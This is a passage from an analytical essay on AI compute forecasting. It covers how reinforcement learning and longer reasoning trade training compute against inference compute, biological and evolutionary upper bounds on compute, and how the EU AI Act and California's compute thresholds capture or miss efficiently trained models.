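Devoting a larger share of training compute to RL hasn't always meant a larger total. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* says that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on further training of a smaller model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic's chief science officer said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, under a fifth of Grok 4's total.

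These models improved quickly all the same. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread begun in 2024, pointed out in a late-2026 comment that OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The comment suggests that large-scale RL gave both companies the same one-time speed-up, but at different times. Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with research. If the comment is right, the change to reasoning models raised the rate of progress once at each company, and a forecaster who treated Anthropic's later doubling as the start of a new trend would count the same cause twice.

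Compute per task is harder to summarise because it varies so much between tasks. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 generated 8,793 tokens per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o generated 711 and solved 24.7%. Ord reports that the evaluation group METR let o3 use up to 16 million tokens for each of its long software and research tasks.

The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls fast, though. According to Epoch AI, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, took some 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months. More generally, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found the same range on tests of knowledge, reasoning,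 mathematics and programming. Cheaper hardware and competition between companies account for part of these declines, so the FLOP needed fall more slowly.

### Two routes to the same capability

In a simplified example, a developer starts with a pretrained model that has 10^11 parameters and took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about as much as GPT-4. The developer wants a gain as large as the one from the move to reasoning models, which Ho and Berg estimate was equivalent to using ten times as much pretraining compute.

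One route is to pretrain with ten times the compute, which under the Chinchilla rule means about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the text. The other is to keep the smaller model, spend an extra 10% of its training compute on RL, and let it write longer answers. DeepSeek's comparison suggests that a plain answer takes about 700 tokens and one with reasoning takes about 8,800. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token.

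| FLOP | Larger pretrained model | Smaller model with RL |
|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 2.0 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| One answer | 4.4 × 10^14 | 1.8 × 10^15 |
| Training plus 10 billion answers | 2.0 × 10^26 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| Training plus 135 billion answers | 2.6 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Training plus 1 trillion answers | 6.4 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^27 |

Training the smaller model takes about a ninth as much compute as training the larger one. But each of its answers takes four times as much, so the two models' total compute is equal after 135 billion answers, which would take about four and a half months at a billion answers a day. After a trillion answers, the smaller model has used nearly three times as much compute in total.

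The crossing point depends heavily on the length of the answers. Ord's figure of 30 times the length of a plain answer would lower it to about 47 billion answers. If the reasoning shrank to a quarter of its length, each answer would take no more compute than the larger model's, and the smaller model would need less total compute however many people used it. The number of tokens in the FrontierMath example fell by more than a factor of four in eight months. The amount of RL matters much less. Even if RL took as much compute as pretraining, as it apparently did for Grok 4, the smaller model would need only a fifth of the larger one's training compute.

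Both totals are correct, but they suit different forecasts. Training compute is the right measure for predicting when anyone could first build the system, and by that measure the old estimate was about nine times too high. Predicting when the system could do a large share of the world's work requires the total that includes use, and by that total the old estimate may have been too low. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models now keep improving even when the compute they spend on a task exceeds the compute used to train them, so a model's training total no longer shows how capable it can become.

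### Learning without human text

RL might still reset the compute requirement if developers could do without pretraining. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue for relying mainly on experience. They say that useful human data is running low and that a system that imitates people can't get far beyond what people know. An agent that acts in the world and gets its rewards from measured results instead of human opinions produces new data as it improves. They expect this data will eventually dwarf the human data used to train today's systems.

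AlphaGo Zero is the best precedent, since it surpassed its predecessors without any human games. R1-Zero also gives some support, since it came within two points of R1 on AIME after DeepSeek's researchers left out human examples of reasoning, which they suspected would limit the model. But R1-Zero began with a pretrained model, and AlphaProof, a mathematics system that is one of Silver and Sutton's leading examples, started from about 100,000 human proofs before generating 100 million of its own.

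An untrained language model would almost never produce a first success for reinforcement learning to build on. If it chose at random among 100,000 possible tokens, it would need about 10^25 attempts to produce a particular five-token answer. In Go, by contrast, even a game between two random players has a winner, so self-play produces a useful signal from the first game. A developer could start the language model on much easier tasks and work up, but someone would have to design a path from random output to useful work in every field.

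Ord argues that a model learns far less per token from RL than from pretraining. In pretraining, each token teaches a model up to about 16 bits at first and perhaps 3 bits later on. In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, a model learns at most one bit per answer, and an answer may run to 10,000 tokens or more. By Ord's figures, GPT-4's pretraining supplied about 3 × 10^13 bits. Learning that many bits through RL, at one bit per 10,000 tokens, would take 3 × 10^17 tokens. At the roughly 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token used to train GPT-4, that is 6 × 10^29 FLOP, more than 1,000 times Grok 4's total.

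That figure is not a firm requirement. Ord points out that much of what a model learns from the internet is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful. Rewards for partial success would also carry more information. And an agent could learn to predict what it will observe next, which would give it something to learn at every step, much as predicting text does in pretraining. The calculation is evidence against learning from rare rewards alone, but it doesn't show how well a system could learn from rich experience.

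The other difficulty with RL is that it tends to produce narrow skills. DeepMind's early RL programs became far better than people at individual Atari games, but Ord notes that training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. DeepMind's Go program couldn't even have played noughts and crosses. Pretraining on text gave AI systems a little ability at almost everything, which RL needs to get started.

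Estimates based on pretraining are almost useless for predicting how much compute it would take to train a broadly capable system from experience alone. AlphaZero took about 10^22 FLOP to master chess, and nobody knows how much more an agent would need to learn language, science and everyday life the same way.

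## What a compute threshold still tells us after a shift

Suppose a forecaster estimates that the leading method, A, would reach some capability with 10^30 FLOP of training, and researchers then invent method B. The old estimate may still be useful, depending on whether the forecaster wants to know how much compute would be enough, how much is necessary, or how much method B will need.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and conversion

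If paradigm A really would reach the capability with 10^30 FLOP, that much compute is still enough after paradigm B arrives, because developers can go back to A. But the forecaster probably got 10^30 by extending a curve that researchers had measured only up to, say, 10^25. If A levels off at 10^28, short of the capability, then 10^30 isn't an upper bound on the compute needed, and B might need 10^33.

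A forecaster who is unsure whether method A would work can use a weaker version of the bound. If there is a 70% chance that A would work with 10^30 FLOP or less, there is at least a 70% chance that some method would work with that much. New inventions can only raise that probability. The old estimate provides no bound in the other 30% of cases.

The same figure is not a lower bound, because method B might need only 10^26 FLOP. If a run of method A fails at 10^27 FLOP, that shows only that method A needs more. A true lower bound has to hold for every possible method, so it tends to be too low to be useful. For example, if every system with the capability had to process at least 10^12 tokens and spend at least one operation on each, the lower bound would be 10^12 FLOP, which an H100 chip performs in about a thousandth of a second.

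The forecaster converts A's requirement into B's by dividing it by B's compute-equivalent gain at 10^30 FLOP, the scale at which A would have reached the capability. Suppose B's gain is 10 in a test at 10^22 FLOP. If the gain is the same at every scale, B needs 10^29 FLOP. If the gain grows tenfold with each 10,000-fold increase in A's compute, it reaches 1,000 at 10^30 FLOP, and B needs only 10^27. The forecaster could distinguish these cases with a second test at 10^24 FLOP, where the gain would be 10 in the first case and about 32 in the second, but would still have to extend the trend over six more orders of magnitude.

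An upper bound on the compute needed gives an upper bound on the date only if somebody keeps paying for larger runs. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, a run of 10^30 FLOP would happen around 2030. But Grok 4's record still stood in mid-2026, partly because developers had found other uses for their compute. A new method can therefore delay the run that would test the old one, without changing how much compute the old one needs.

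### When does a brain give an upper bound?

In the exchange with Mark Xu described earlier, Vanessa Kosoy worked out when a biological estimate would be an upper bound on the compute AI needs. According to Xu, researchers find the best algorithm for any given amount of compute soon after that compute becomes available. If so, AI should need the same amount of compute to match biology if biology uses the best possible algorithm, and less if it doesn't. Kosoy added the condition that evolution must not have found an algorithm of a kind that people can't discover.

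It is unclear which of biology's computations to count. Kosoy noted that in 2008 hardware passed Moravec's estimate for running a brain without producing human-level AI. GPT-4 has since exceeded the estimate for one lifetime of learning, if we leave out Cotra's extra factor of 1,000, and it isn't human-level AI either. So either a lifetime of brain activity is the wrong thing to count, or researchers don't find the best algorithm as quickly as Xu supposed. Byrnes would choose the second explanation.

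Kosoy also pointed out that this argument doesn't cover the estimates based on brain-sized networks, to which Cotra gave most of her weight. Those estimates combine the size of a brain with the scaling laws of modern algorithms, so they don't describe anything that biology did. Modern algorithms might stop improving before they reach the goal, and their successors might need a quite different amount of training for a network of the same size.

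### A trillion times more compute

Daniel Kokotajlo tried to support an upper bound by asking what people could build with a given amount of compute. He imagined that computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016, so that developers could train systems with 10^35 FLOP where they had really used 10^23. He suggested five projects for the following five years:

- Enlarge AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, to the size of a human brain, and train it on 30,000 video games as well as text and video.
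- Train a language model with 10^17 parameters, combine many copies into organisations that divide up work, and keep the organisations that perform best.
- Rerun evolution in a detailed virtual world. By Cotra's figures this would have to be a million times as efficient as nature.
- Simulate brains based loosely on a scan of a real one. A simulated year would take about 10^25 FLOP, so the budget would cover 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.
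- Let programs search through engineering designs and test them in very detailed simulations.

Kokotajlo gave a 90% probability that about 10^35 FLOP of compute would have led to transformative AI by the end of 2020. Cotra's median estimate of the compute required was also about 10^35 FLOP, so she would have given about 50%. Kokotajlo calculated that someone who answered 80% should expect transformative AI around 2040, compared with Cotra's estimate of around 2050.

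The strength of this argument is that only one project has to work. If each of the five had an independent 40% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 92%. But the projects could easily fail for the same reason. If there were a 30% chance that all five lacked some essential idea, the chance of success couldn't exceed 70%, however many projects of the same type he added.

One reviewer objected that Kokotajlo had described the projects' inputs and left readers to imagine impressive results. Another reader proposed a small test of the brain simulations. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or about $3 worth of compute. Yet the reader knew of no simulation as capable as a real worm. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron than people are. He considered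 this project the least likely of his to succeed, though still more likely than not.

Nobody in the discussion knew whether researchers had tried that exact search, so the worm is weak evidence. Still, compute was hardly a constraint in that case, and researchers didn't know which details of a neuron matter. Even if Kokotajlo is right, his upper bound is loose. It is 200 million times Grok 4's training compute, and a better method could need any amount below that.

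### Corrections to the evolution estimate

Cotra's highest estimate, 10^41 FLOP for all animal brains since neurons evolved, looks like the safest upper bound because evolution did produce human intelligence. She multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^21 animals alive at a time and 10^4 FLOP per second for each. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected corrections that other people had proposed:

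| Correction | Resulting estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Add a simulated world about as detailed as Minecraft or a weather model | Still about 10^41 |
| Allow for the possibility that evolution was lucky | 10^41 to 10^47 |
| Count all the computation that Earth's energy supply could plausibly have supported | 10^45 |
| Simulate the atoms of living things and their surroundings | 10^60 |
| Allow for a paradigm shift | No figure |

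The first four rows cover 19 orders of magnitude, mainly because nobody knows how much detail a rerun of evolution would need. Ahuja and Schmidt proposed lowering the energy-based figure to 2 × 10^40, assuming that nature turned energy into computation no more efficiently than the human body does. They acknowledged that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. Their figure may therefore be an upper bound on the computing animals did, but not on the compute people would need to rerun evolution.

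A paradigm shift can't change how much computation evolution performed. It can only make that figure irrelevant, and critics of Cotra's report disagree about how that would affect when advanced AI arrives. Yudkowsky expected new paradigms to bring it much sooner. Jennifer Lin thought it might need a paradigm more efficient than deep learning, and that the necessary breakthroughs could take well over 30 years. In that case, a requirement of 10^28 FLOP would be far below Cotra's median but still give a later date. Ahuja and Schmidt conclude that whether a paradigm shift makes the date earlier or later depends on whether the methods of 2020 would have worked with enough compute.

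### One number for hardware and methods

Many forecasting models use effective compute instead of assuming a particular paradigm, but this works badly if the gain from better methods depends on scale. With the invented gains above, 10^24 FLOP used on B is equivalent to 10^26 used on A, and 10^27 used on B is equivalent to 10^30. From the smaller run to the larger, physical compute grows 1,000-fold and effective compute grows 10,000-fold, even though the method is the same. A forecaster who measured the gain of 100 at the smaller scale and applied it to the larger run would estimate 10^29 effective FLOP, which is ten times too low.

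*GATE* also acknowledges that its model treats different kinds of progress alike if they raise effective compute. One new design might make previously impossible tasks possible while saving little compute on old ones, and another technique might reduce the compute needed for every existing task without adding new ones. The paper also cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who found that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. Some steps have to wait for others, so adding chips doesn't speed them up. Automation could therefore come earlier or later than the model predicts, but *GATE* doesn't model these effects separately, on the grounds that too little is known about them.

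*GATE* has an optional setting that assigns probabilities to several possible relations between compute and automation. The model's simulated investors revise those probabilities as they see results. This is a sensible way to handle an unknown requirement, but it is less suited to one that changes when somebody invents a new method.

Another approach is to measure capability directly and bring in compute afterward. Ho and colleagues did this with the capability score that they fitted across 38 tests, using the relation

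capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where b rises as methods improve and k is the benefit of extra compute. They assume that k is the same for old and new methods, so the gain doesn't depend on scale, and explain that they lack the data to test this. Their estimates of k from three generations of Meta's Llama models range from 0.12 to 0.20. The 0.51-point lead of o1 over GPT-4o would be worth 13 times as much training compute at the highest value and 70 times as much at the lowest.

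The score does better at predicting performance by date, which doesn't require k. Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood in September 2024, just before reasoning models took over, and found that it slightly underestimated performance over the following year. Every later model that set a record was a reasoning model, so the trend roughly survived a change of method. In a separate fit, the rate of progress almost doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. But the fit placed the change in April 2024, several months before o1, and the same procedure detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. Reasoning models may therefore not fully explain the apparent acceleration.

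The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, combines the two approaches in its December 2025 model. The model relates the length of tasks AI can complete to effective compute, then extrapolates to AI that could do all the programming at a leading AI company. To represent a new paradigm, a user would have to assume faster software progress or change the relation between effective compute and task length.

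### FLOP figures in law

Lawmakers have used compute thresholds to decide which AI models to regulate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the EU's two thresholds. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

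California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers must publish information about models above that threshold, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

The AI Act and California's law both count more than pretraining. A recital of the AI Act includes all computation meant to improve a model before release, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's definition names reinforcement learning. Neither law counts the inference compute people use after release.

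Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that EU rules have allowed the Commission since August 2, 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 and that it will take full effect in 2028.

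### Which models the thresholds catch

The table compares the thresholds with estimates of training compute given earlier and with the capability scores from Ho and colleagues:

| Model | Training FLOP | Capability score | Above 10^25 (EU) | Above 10^26 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.60 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 × 10^26 | 2.09 | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.51 | Yes | Yes |
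| GPT-5 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.65 | Yes | No |

If these estimates are right, California's threshold covers GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 but not GPT-5, which is more capable than either. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would also fall below it, judging by Anthropic's account. The EU's lower threshold covers all four models in the table, but probably not DeepSeek-R1, which took a few times 10^24 FLOP to train and far outscored GPT-4o in competition mathematics.

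Reasoning training causes this even though both laws count its compute. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 10% for reinforcement learning. The total is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. With the roughly tenfold gain that Epoch AI estimated for early reasoning models, the model would perform like one pretrained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

Longer answers can also improve a model's performance without adding to its training compute. At the less favourable of the exchange rates *GATE* assumes between training and inference compute, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and given 100 times its usual inference compute would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator could count inference compute too, but the amount depends on the user and the task, so the same model would be above the threshold for some customers and below it for others.

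The guidelines cover some other ways a model can gain capability from compute spent elsewhere. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the compute total for a model distilled from a larger one must include the larger model's compute. Without this rule, developers could easily use distillation to avoid the threshold.

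Companies that modify another company's model face a different rule. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that they normally become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Adding reasoning training worth 5% of the original compute would fall far below that threshold, although it could greatly change the model's abilities. The Commission could still decide that the modification changes the model significantly, which is the underlying test.

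### For and against a first filter

A regulator who exempts every model below a certain number of FLOP is treating that number as a lower bound on the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. An estimate based on existing methods can't establish such a bound. For example, if a capability took 10^25 FLOP in 2024 and methods become three times as efficient each year, it would take about 10^24 by 2026. If they become ten times as efficient each year, which is Anson Ho's best guess for recent progress, it would take 10^23, the EU's threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose.

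The EU's compute threshold is easier to defend than California's because it only creates a presumption. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general-purpose AI obligations* explains that the legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that crosses 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet that test, but its provider can contest this, and the Commission can designate other models on different grounds. Errors in either direction can therefore be corrected. In California, the threshold is part of the definition of a "frontier model", so a model below 10^26 FLOP doesn't qualify, whatever its capabilities.

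Compute is also convenient to measure. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for capability, but prefers it because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. A developer can calculate it from the planned size and data before training starts. Capability tests come later, and their results can depend heavily on the software around the model.

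A high threshold also exempts small developers. At the 2025 price quoted earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost nearly $7 million, which few universities or start-ups would spend on one model. That protection weakens as compute gets cheaper.

Scale-dependent methods strengthen the case for limiting compute outright. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters also wanted to restrict research on algorithms, because they expected the compute needed for a given capability to fall threefold a year. If most of that progress depends on larger runs, the cap itself will slow it, and there is less need to restrict research. For example, method B from earlier gives a gain of 100 to a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 to one who can use 10^27. Forethought also doubts that anyone could keep enlarging training runs while holding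 back algorithms, since larger runs would make better methods easier to notice.

Compute can be hard to measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, compares estimates based on the hardware used with estimates based on the number of parameters, and notes that complex designs are hard to assess. The choice of threshold also reflects the models that exist when it is set. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models, then raised it to 10^23 after deciding that some of its examples, which non-commercial groups had trained for research, were unrepresentative. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the final figure drew on eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. A new way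 of training models of that size could make the figure obsolete.

A fixed threshold also becomes less suitable for the EU's own test over time. The most advanced models are now trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP, so exceeding that figure is increasingly weak evidence that a model is among them. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. But raising it would identify the largest models more precisely while missing more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

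The kind of system that Byrnes expects would be the hardest case for all three thresholds, because it might take 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which is below all of them. If it learned to control machines but couldn't produce language, images or video, it would also fail the other half of the EU's usual test for a general-purpose model. The guidelines allow exceptions for models that turn out to be general, but the Commission would first have to learn that the model existed, and a group that trained it on ten chips might not attract much attention.
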